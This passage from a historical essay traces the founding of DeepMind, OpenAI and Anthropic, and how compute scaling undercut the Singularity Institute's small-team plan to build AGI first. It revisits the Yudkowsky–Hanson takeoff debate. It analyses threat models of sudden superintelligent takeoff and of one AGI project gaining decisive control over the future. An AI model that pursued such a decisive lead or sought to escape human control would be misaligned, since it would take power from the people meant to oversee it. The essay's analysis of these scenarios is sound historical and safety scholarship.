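Legg described how that could happen in the early 2020s in a talk in London on Halloween 2009. Wood's *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009) summarises the last slide. Desktop computers would perform a thousand trillion operations a second. Researchers would have powerful algorithms for neural networks and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, and the most promising would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop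 machine. An almost human-level program might then suddenly become superintelligent, and there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI to make it safe.

Legg predicted a takeoff as sudden as Yudkowsky's, but his would start in a crowded field and need a supercomputer. He was right that many groups would be building large neural networks on very big machines by the early 2020s, and that nobody would have a theory of Friendly AI. Neuroscience turned out to matter less than he expected.

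He based his dates on trends in hardware. After reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil in about 2001, he came to believe that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use the extra power and data would become more valuable, so people would look harder for them and probably find them. On this view, AGI still needs new ideas, but when people find them depends largely on the hardware. In 2011 he gave a mean date of 2028 for human-level AGI.

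### An attic on Russell Square

Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London, where Hassabis was studying neuroscience after a career designing video games. They founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis since their school days. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference, because he wanted one minute with Peter Thiel, who funded it.

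Hassabis spoke at the summit that August and proposed copying the brain's general methods of processing information, rather than copying its wiring or writing rules by hand. His opening slide showed DeepMind's logo in public for the first time. Legg also spoke, about an automatic test of machine intelligence. An attendee's blog post, *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), called his talk the most interesting of the event.

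The institute gave Hassabis an audience, and Yudkowsky introduced him to Thiel, one of its biggest donors. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, where Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, planned to win him over by talking about chess. DeepMind, which had rejected the institute's plan, raised £2 million. Thiel and his firm put in £1.4 million of that (about $2.25 million), roughly nine times what Thiel gave the institute that year.

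Jaan Tallinn has said that he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, although people sometimes name him as another of its original backers. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, invested in DeepMind after a lunch with Hassabis in about 2012. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists there, a danger Musk had not considered.

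According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders believed that understanding the risks put them in a special position to protect the world. The institute's reason for building is very similar. But DeepMind was a company from the start, with investors and products to consider, and it was willing to begin before it knew how to make an AGI safe.

### The sale to Google

DeepMind's first office was in an attic on Russell Square in London. It might have stayed a small team for longer if other companies had not started paying so much for AI researchers. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two students trained a neural network that recognised objects in photographs surprisingly well, and then auctioned themselves. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million.

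Metz and colleagues write that Hassabis had always promised his staff independence, and that the auction convinced him he had no choice but to sell. Hodson, by contrast, writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by making games, but that Google could offer it much more money and computing power. Both accounts can be true, since a company with enough cash for its current work may still be unable to keep up with richer ones. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to Hodson, or $650 million, according to Metz and colleagues.

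The LessWrong post *Book review*, about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes Hassabis as someone who thinks of himself as a pure scientist but also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science-fiction novel whose choices decide a war between two intelligent species. The reviewer suspects that these ambitions conflict. Someone who hoped to play the decisive part in the arrival of AGI had good reason to care who owned the laboratory, while a pure scientist might not mind.

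DeepMind's founders tried to keep control by asking that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee its AGI. Facebook offered them more money but refused these conditions, and Google accepted them. Hodson reports that DeepMind and Google also signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist. One of his sources thought the contract had real legal force.

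An ethics board met for the first time on 14 August 2015, at SpaceX. Five years after the sale, DeepMind still had not said who was on the board, though another of Hodson's sources said its members included all three founders. Outsiders could not tell how independent the board was, or who would decide that DeepMind had built an AGI and that the contract now applied.

DeepMind's health division gives some idea of how well such arrangements hold up. Suleyman had set up a panel of outsiders to review its work with British hospitals. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly for show. Its chairman disagreed and said it was unusually free because members could speak openly. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division into its own health business, and the hospitals got three days' notice. The panel had weaker powers than the Ethics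 Board, so this doesn't prove that the board would have failed. But in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and DeepMind became the centre of Google's AI work, even though it had wanted to keep AGI out of Google's control.

DeepMind began with something close to the small-team scenario, in which a few talented people with an idea from neuroscience could make real progress towards AGI. By selling to Google, it gave up on both the small team and the modest hardware. In 2017 it spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million. Its founders still seem to have thought that the first AGI might determine much of what happened afterwards, since they saw a need for a special contract about who would control it.

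### Someone other than Google

The sale also helped to create OpenAI, DeepMind's first big rival. Musk had lost his stake in DeepMind and any influence that came with it. In July 2015, at his birthday party, he quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who imagined many kinds of intelligence competing until the best won. Musk said machines would then destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist". Metz and colleagues trace OpenAI to a dinner a few weeks later between Musk, some researchers, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator.

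The idea was at least two months older. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages that came out when Musk later sued the company. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world.

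This is a short version of the institute's case for going first, with Google as the careless project. Altman later said Yudkowsky had played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI, so the likeness is probably not a coincidence. But Altman asked for less than Yudkowsky did, because he wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement" but did not say that anyone had to solve it before building.

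In June Altman proposed starting small, with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. He, Musk, Bill Gates and two other rich technologists would form a governing group, which would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Musk agreed to everything, and neither man asked how anyone would correct the five if they were wrong.

OpenAI had to look well funded to attract researchers. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought this would sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. He told them to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not give. According to a 2024 statement by OpenAI, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

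The founders said they wanted a different outcome from the one in the small-team scenario, with AI spread widely. Brockman told a journalist that many agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. This works only if no system gets far ahead of the rest. In private, Musk was less sure that no system would. He told Brockman in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a victory for its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be very bad.

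In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk to argue that publishing everything could make the world less safe, and included a link to a blog post making that case. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied to his colleagues that the post was about a hard takeoff. In that scenario, he wrote, if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, open research would help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware build the unsafe kind. He thought OpenAI should become less open as AGI came closer. The "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and it was fine not to share the science, though sharing helped with recruiting for now. Musk answered "Yup". The institute had publicly stated a similar view about secrecy years before.

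### What changed in 2017

In February 2016 Sutskever still thought ideas were the main obstacle. He told Musk that nobody could build AGI yet "because we lack key ideas", and that computers might also be too slow, though there was no way to tell. He said that top people produced powerful ideas, and that massive clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less.

Within eighteen months he had largely changed his mind. OpenAI was training a program to play the competitive video game Dota 2, and found that this took far more computing power than it had expected. In a June 2017 update, which OpenAI (2024) published in a timeline of its dispute with Musk, Sutskever explained why small laboratories were losing ground. A large cluster had once been useful mainly for running many experiments at the same time. He thought this was a minor advantage, because 95% of progress came from running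 big experiments quickly, and an academic laboratory could do that about as well as Google. Then researchers learned to combine hundreds of processors on a single experiment, so it could be a hundred times bigger than one machine could manage and still finish in about the same time. According to Sutskever, a group now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

In July Sutskever went further, writing that neural networks, among the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, had been right all along and only needed modern hardware. Breakthroughs, he said, had usually come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of what they are doing if results take much longer. He argued that computer speed therefore limits which ideas researchers can discover, and that if the computers were too slow, "no amount of cleverness will result in AGI". Several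 ideas were still missing, such as how to make a system curious or able to look for causes, but he expected researchers with enough hardware to find them, as physicists would find the laws of nature with a big enough particle accelerator.

McCarthy thought that the computers of the 1960s were fast enough and only the program was missing. Sutskever answers that you need fast computers to find the program, even if the finished program could run on a smaller one. This is a serious problem for the small-team scenario, whatever the exact cost of an AGI.

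OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, and Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and another $5–6 million to run it for a year. He also wanted OpenAI to grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020. Spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially, but he thought that less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough for AGI.

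His forecasts were too optimistic. He expected "completely solved" robotics and AIs that consistently won programming competitions within three years, and neither had happened by 2020. He was right about hardware, though, and OpenAI acted on that view.

Sutskever still hoped for a decisive lead. He proposed securing an "overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a new kind of chip, to put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. With enough funding, he thought, OpenAI would have a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He also thought that within four years, researchers with the right algorithm might run an experiment overnight and wake up to an AGI. He expected much of the advantage to come from hardware, rather than from a new idea as in the small-team scenario. His plan is hard to reconcile with a world of many equally capable agents.

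The new plan needed more money than donors were likely to give. Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and later, at a date he could not guess, a government project. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed that it needed a for-profit company but demanded a majority of the shares and full control. Metz and colleagues report that he wanted to join it to his car company Tesla. The others refused, and he left in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company inside the nonprofit that capped what investors could earn. Microsoft provided $1 billion that year.

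OpenAI published these emails to defend itself against Musk in court, and chose ones that helped its case. They are better evidence about computing power than about who behaved well, because Sutskever wrote his updates long before the lawsuit, to explain what OpenAI needed.

### The charter and the lawsuit

In April 2018, between Musk's departure and the deal with Microsoft, OpenAI published a charter. In it, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence AGI's effect on society, because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. It also made the unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that cared about safety, shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

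The promise follows from the case for going first, though the Singularity Institute's plan had no such commitment. If the aim is for a careful group to win, it shouldn't matter which one does, and two careful groups racing each other would both have less time for safety. But OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to compete. OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether a rival shared its values and how close it was to building AGI, and they would have a strong incentive to conclude that the rival fell short on one or the other.

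In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him to build AI for the benefit of humanity. Investors put pressure on the board, employees threatened to leave with Altman, and within five days the board agreed to reinstate him. The board had the legal power to remove him, and the nonprofit was supposed to keep control of the company that raised the billions, but by then the company's investors and staff had more influence than the board.

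Musk sued Altman and OpenAI, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had paid for. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a jury took two hours to reject his claims. The jurors found that he had sued after the three-year limit and did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its founding promises. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

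### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who had argued with the institute's strategists in 2011 and 2013, later became a researcher at OpenAI and led its work on GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020. Metz and colleagues report that he was unhappy about the Microsoft deal because he thought it was making OpenAI too commercial. He and some others at OpenAI asked the board to remove Altman, and when this failed, they left. About 15 people started Anthropic in 2021.

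Amodei has since denied that he left because of Microsoft or commercialisation as such. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said the disagreement was about how to do these things, and that it was better to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to argue with someone else's vision. The two accounts differ about his motives, but in both he concluded that others at the company were not the right people to lead it.

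Anthropic's link to the institute's circle is clearer in the people and money than in the plan. Tallinn, one of the institute's donors, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Legg says that he and Amodei had discussed AGI safety on and off since about 2005. But Anthropic's method was closer to the view Amodei defended in 2013, when he doubted that designers had to think about safety at the lowest level of the system.

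Anthropic explained its reasons for building in "Core Views on AI Safety", an essay from March 2023. Large models behave differently from small ones, so some dangers may appear only in the large ones. Some safety methods also need capable models, such as having a model criticise and correct its own answers. Researchers studying these problems therefore need access to frontier models, which cost so much to train that a company needs commercial revenue to pay for them.

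The institute wanted a theory before it built anything, while Anthropic planned almost the reverse, building the system first to learn what the theory should be. Anthropic's approach better answers Karnofsky's 2012 complaint that complicated plans usually fail if nobody can test them along the way. Yudkowsky would reply that tests on a weak system may not show how a much stronger one will behave, and Anthropic admitted in its essay that this might be true.

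The argument supports having access to frontier models more than starting another company to train them. Amodei and his colleagues already had that access at OpenAI. They needed a new company only because they did not trust OpenAI to use the models well, so their decision still relied on the old premise that other builders would not take enough care. The argument also gives no point at which a company should stop, because each new generation of models may contain dangers that the last one did not, and so there is always a safety reason to train the next.

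Anthropic dropped more of the small-team scenario than the other two companies. Its founders had just helped to show how much language models improve with size, so they never expected modest hardware or a few people with a secret insight to be enough to reach AGI. Their case for building also did not require a sudden takeoff inside one project. Anthropic hoped to influence the rest of the industry through its research and example, which required it to stay near the front but not to be the only company there. By the end of 2023 it had accepted investments of $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google, the company that OpenAI's founders had wanted to beat.

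### Did they speed up the race?

Metz and colleagues call it a paradox that the people most worried about AI are among the most determined to build it. Suleyman sees no contradiction, because he thinks the technology has huge benefits and we should aim to reduce its dangers without stopping it. His view explains why a worried person might want AGI to exist, but critics mostly ask the narrower question of whether each new company gave the world more or less time to make AGI safe.

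Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg about the common criticism that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic went into the business for the sake of safety but may have accelerated AI's capabilities far more. Legg partly agreed. He thought DeepMind had sped things up, since it could take on bigger projects than most academic groups, and its Go program, AlphaGo, had changed some people's minds. But DeepMind had nothing to do with ImageNet, the image-recognition test that drew a lot of investment into the field. He also thought much of DeepMind's work would have happened before long anyway, because researchers about to publish an idea often find that someone else has just had it too.

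He also credited DeepMind with helping safety research. It had always had an AGI safety group, which made the subject more respectable. Around 2013 its first safety researcher, who had already published on the subject, agreed to work on it only part-time because he feared that giving up his other research would hurt his career.

The emails give the critics some support. OpenAI's founding set off a fight over researchers. On the day OpenAI announced itself, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the team. OpenAI responded by raising each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later Musk wanted to offer still more, and told Brockman that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". Altman and Musk were already writing like people in a race when OpenAI had published almost nothing.

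But companies were already bidding for researchers in 2012, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. The effect of a particular product is easier to see. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google hurried to release its own chatbot. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude in spring 2022 and, by its own account, held it back for safety research. Holding it back gained only a few months, because OpenAI did not wait. This supports the companies' claim that one developer cannot slow the others by holding back, but it also shows that one of these companies could speed the others up.

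The founders also distrusted one another, often reasonably, and each time they acted on that distrust they added another company trying to build AGI. Musk helped found OpenAI after losing his influence over DeepMind, and Amodei founded Anthropic after failing to change OpenAI. In March 2023 Musk started xAI to compete with OpenAI.

We can't know how much later AGI research would have reached its present state without these companies. Legg's defence is plausible for DeepMind's early years and weaker for ChatGPT, which changed what Google did. His defence also creates a problem for the original reason to build, because if several groups usually have the same idea at about the same time, a careful company can't expect its ideas to give it a large enough lead to stop the careless ones.

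## What computing power did to the scenario, 2012–2026

By 2017 Sutskever no longer believed that a small organisation could afford the hardware for AGI, and most of the evidence since then supports him. But some of the most important ideas came from small groups with ordinary equipment, and each year developers need much less computing power to reach the same level of ability. The small-team scenario was therefore more accurate than one would guess from today's budgets.

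### From two graphics cards to a factor of 300,000

A small team, Hinton and his two students, built the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 and trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. They had some new tricks, but the basic design, a network whose layers scan an image for patterns, dated from the 1980s. Their success also depended on a collection of more than a million labelled photographs and a cheap processor fast enough to train a network on them, both of which earlier researchers had lacked. McCarthy had thought nearly the reverse, that only the program was missing.

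The equipment did not stay cheap for long. Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated in OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since AlexNet, doubling about every three and a half months. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would have given less than a tenfold gain over the same period. Much of the rest came from running many chips at once. In 2000 a small team could hope that hardware would get cheap enough if it waited. A team that waited from 2012 to 2018 could repeat the leaders' old results at home, but it would have fallen thousands of times further behind them in computing power.

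Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers like to build their own understanding of a subject into a program. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and then a simpler method that searches or learns on a much bigger computer overtakes it. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes his conclusion that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". It also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noticed in 1998, before the Singularity Institute existed, that AI tended to improve as fast as researchers got better hardware.

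Sutton's lesson counts against Lenat's Cyc and against Yudkowsky's plan to have programmers write much of a mind's lower layers by hand. It is consistent with the belief that the right method is simple, and somebody still has to invent the general methods. A few famous cases also can't show how much computing power is enough, so researchers needed measurements to find out.

### What ten times the compute buys

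Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, Amodei among them, supplied some in 2020. They trained language models of many sizes and found that the models' errors shrank along a smooth curve as size, data and computing power grew. A common form of this scaling law is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α come from fitting the curve to real models, and α sets how quickly extra computing power reduces the rest of the loss.

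Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an α of 0.093 on small models and put the loss floor, E, at 1.9. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.9, which is 1.0 above that floor. Ten times the computing power multiplies the 1.0 by 10^(−0.093), or about 0.81, so the loss falls to 2.71. The model's typical probability for the correct token rises from 5.5% to 6.7%. Halving the 1.0 would take about 1,700 times the computing power.

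The value of α depends on the text and on how developers divide it into tokens. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind got 0.154 in 2022. With that value, multiplying computing power by ten removes 30% of the avoidable loss instead of 19%, and halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times as much computing power.

These returns can be better than they look. Most tokens are easy to guess, so a small fall in the average loss can come from getting the hard ones right, such as the answer at the end of a calculation. The curve is also predictable, so a company could train a few cheap models, extend the line, and forecast the loss of a much bigger model before paying for it. This made a very large budget easier to justify.

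The scaling laws have roughly the shape of the "intelligence fizzle" in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper. Progress continued anyway, partly because companies were willing to spend exponentially more, which a small team could not do however good its programmers were.

Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected an expensive mistake by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who had advised putting most of any extra computing power into a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase the size of the model and the amount of text it reads equally. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so ten times the computing power is enough to train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text. Later researchers traced the earlier advice partly to experiments on models that were too small. A team that could afford only small experiments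 would have been at greater risk of making the same kind of mistake.

### What the leaders spend

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, and the cost of training has grown more slowly than computing power, by 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a $1 million project becomes a $150 million one in four years. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, compared with the 5,000 processors Sutskever asked for in 2017.

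Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build. The $10 billion that Sutskever had set as an upper limit for AGI's hardware would pay for about a quarter of one. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter's spending came to several million dollars an hour, about as much as the Singularity Institute's staff had in mind for a full year of their Friendly AI team.

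Commitments for later years are larger. Anthropic's are roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Five large technology companies may together spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure that year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026).

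Staff numbers have also grown. OpenAI had 55 people when Sutskever argued for more hardware. In March 2026 it planned to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 within the year, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026).

These figures overstate the resources needed to invent AGI. Much of the computing power is used to answer customers' questions, and many of the new employees will sell products to businesses, so a small team with no customers would need neither. The rising cost of training is better evidence because it excludes the cost of serving customers, and it still counts against the claim that modest hardware would be enough. A finished AGI might run on a cheap machine. But the companies closest to building one have used machines that no small organisation could buy, and the institute planned to build AGI before they did.

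### Ideas from small groups

The transformer is the best evidence for the small-team view. Eight authors, most of them at Google, published this neural network design in 2017, and almost every leading language model since has used some version of it. The group was about the size of Goertzel's Novamente team, and it trained its best model in three and a half days on one eight-processor machine that a small company could have bought.

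But Google's researchers had built a translation program. Other people turned its design into general-purpose models, using thousands of times as much computing power. Google got no lasting lead because its researchers published the design, which OpenAI used to build GPT-3. This example supports the claim that a small group can find a key idea, but not the claim that the same group can then use it to build AGI.

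Progress in methods, or algorithmic progress, has also been very fast. The simplest way to measure it is to pick a level of performance and track the least computing power needed to reach it each year. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less computing power. They warned that this figure might greatly understate progress, because the measurement starts only once somebody has reached the chosen level. A method that first makes an ability possible may save astronomically more, since older methods might never have achieved it with any realistic amount of computing power.

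Estimates for language models are higher and much less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single ability score. They assumed that a model's score equals k × log(F) + b, where F is the computing power used to train it and b is the quality of its methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that one company had trained in the same way, and got 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. If b rises by that much and the score stays the same, log(F) can fall by 0.297/0.168, so the computing power needed falls about sixfold every year. However, the three model families they used gave very different values of k, and the plausible range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold.

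Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post on MIRI's governance site, estimates sixty. A reply on LessWrong argues that sixty is too high but that three, another common estimate, is too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", but most of it suggests that progress is fast. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was trained with the same amount of computing power as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

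Even at the lower estimates, efficiency gains greatly reduce the computing power a small team needs. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a run that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). At a tenfold annual improvement, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $100,000 in four years, even if chips got no cheaper. If someone builds an AGI, a small team may well be able to build another soon afterward.

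But the build-it-first plan needed the small team to be first, and these estimates mostly measure how little computing power someone needs to repeat what a leader has already done. Part of the saving also depends on the leader's models. Epoch AI thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms, and one way to get good data is to have a stronger model write it. An early example was DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability and took about 3% as much computing power to train, but it could not have been made this way until someone had trained BERT. Good data from other sources is also expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on it.

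### Gains that need a large machine

If progress runs at tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, released nearly six years after GPT-2, should use computing power about a million times more efficiently. This is hard to believe, because the two models share the same general design. Better data may explain part of the gain. Another possible explanation is that some methods help much more on large machines than on small ones.

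Gundlach and colleagues tested this second explanation. Anson Ho and others had estimated in 2024 that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Because their effects overlapped, the whole set, including the switch from LSTMs (the standard design before the transformer), reduced it by a factor of 7.9, not the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after the team added published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total was less than a factor of 100.

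They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The gap grew because the transformer's loss falls more steeply as computing power increases. Extending the two curves gave the transformer an advantage of about 77-fold at the scale of a typical notable model in 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023. Hoffmann's advice about model size and data, which also matters more on large machines, added a factor of 3.7, and everything else together added 2.6. Multiplying these two factors by the 2023 figure gives about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the better balance of size and data account for 88% of that total.

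On small machines, by contrast, methods may have improved only about twentyfold in the decade. Ordinary hardware improvements would have given about a 32-fold gain over the same period.

The weak point is the extrapolation from small models to large ones. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Epoch AI objects that the results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, and that the curves might bend within that range. Gundlach and colleagues admit that their exact multipliers depend heavily on how steeply the LSTM's curve falls. They also did no experiments on data, which Epoch AI thinks better explains the most recent gains, since models kept improving during a year when training runs grew little. The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size, and an earlier comparison in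 speech recognition also found that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do.

If the direction is right, a team without large machines benefits less from everything the field publishes. It also can't tell which of its own ideas are good, because an idea that would be decisive on a large machine may look mediocre or even make results worse on a small one, and a sensible team would drop it. Sutskever argued in 2017 that computer speed limits which ideas researchers can discover, and this effect would explain how. If the team does find such an idea and a richer rival hears about it, the rival will gain more from it.

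People with little equipment still find real improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips, and each new record adds to public knowledge about training. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* studied the contest as a miniature of the field, but noted that it cannot capture effects that depend on scale. The contest is therefore good evidence that a lone programmer can contribute, but not that one could work out how to build the largest models.

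The claim that the main obstacle is missing ideas was therefore about half true. The field did need ideas, and two may account for most of the gain in efficiency, but people mostly found out how good those ideas were by spending money.

### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. After three days it was stronger than any person. It also had a simpler design than earlier versions, with one neural network instead of two. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson.

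Yudkowsky recalled that in their 2008 debate Hanson had expected ability to come from accumulated knowledge and from many specialised parts supplied by different companies. People had built up knowledge of Go for centuries, but DeepMind's program became stronger when its designers discarded all of it. One laboratory had done this without buying parts from other companies. In about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to every professional to being far beyond human reach, and none of them had redesigned itself. Yudkowsky argued that if a better architecture alone could do that, rapid gains did not require self-improvement. He conceded that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI.

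Hanson replied that he had never denied that a simple tool could be superhuman at one task. Computers have long sorted lists and fitted lines to data better than people can, using simple, widely useful methods. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and expected more. He was asking whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. In his experience, most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and the details of the combination matter more than the architecture of any one tool. He therefore thought that finding one more tool was very little evidence about whether a few of them would ever be enough.

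Hanson's reply was fair in 2017 but has held up poorly. One commenter on it, who leaned towards his view, said it would take long-run data showing AI systems getting more capable without getting more complex to shift that view. Language models then provided something close to this. Developers kept much the same design and made it larger, and the models learned to write, translate and program without a separate module for each task. Yudkowsky was right that a simple architecture could replace a great deal of hand-built detail.

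AlphaGo Zero was much weaker evidence for the small-team scenario. Yudkowsky mentioned that it used four of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, but that was the hardware it played on. Training it took far more computing power, and was the largest run in *AI and Compute*, at 300,000 times the size of AlexNet's. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critique of his views on takeoff, adds that its successor AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs and played far more games than a human expert could in a lifetime. AlphaZero needed much more experience than people do to learn Go, and got it by playing very fast on a lot of hardware.

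It did not give DeepMind a lasting lead in Go either. Yudkowsky had suggested that if nobody else could build such a program, it would be because of Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise. In 2019 David Wu, a researcher at the trading firm Jane Street, trained a program called KataGo in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. KataGo was stronger than Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, which had needed thousands of processors. Wu could build on DeepMind's published papers, and Hanson had expected improvements to spread this way.

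By 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had made a different mistake from the one Hanson had accused him of. In a conversation with Ngo about AI forecasting and how his arguments about self-improvement had held up, he said he had concentrated on the most interesting way for AI to advance quickly and had missed a more boring one, "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something and actually getting progress". In a comment on the same series of conversations, he wrote that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had argued to Hanson. He still believed that a sufficiently capable AI would improve itself explosively, but said he had always meant this as a description of what happens once an AI is far enough along, not of how it reaches human level.

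Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered that anyone who had known in 2008 that a surprising revolution was coming should have been less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding AGI. Yudkowsky largely accepted the general point, but denied that his original argument was false. Both positions are reasonable. Yudkowsky's theory of what happens after human level hasn't been tested. But he presented the boring route mainly as a failure of Hanson's objections, when it was at least as bad for his own plan. The institute had hoped to build AGI first by understanding minds better than anyone else. If 10,000 TPUs could replace much of that understanding, the advantage went to whoever owned them.

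### Leads of a few months

Big companies turned out to be quite good at copying one another, which gave a small team less reason to hope for a long lead. In a 2025 ranking by Ho and colleagues, the top ten models came from several companies and scored within about 0.2 points of each other. The leading score rose by 0.55 points a year, so the gap was equal to about four months of progress.

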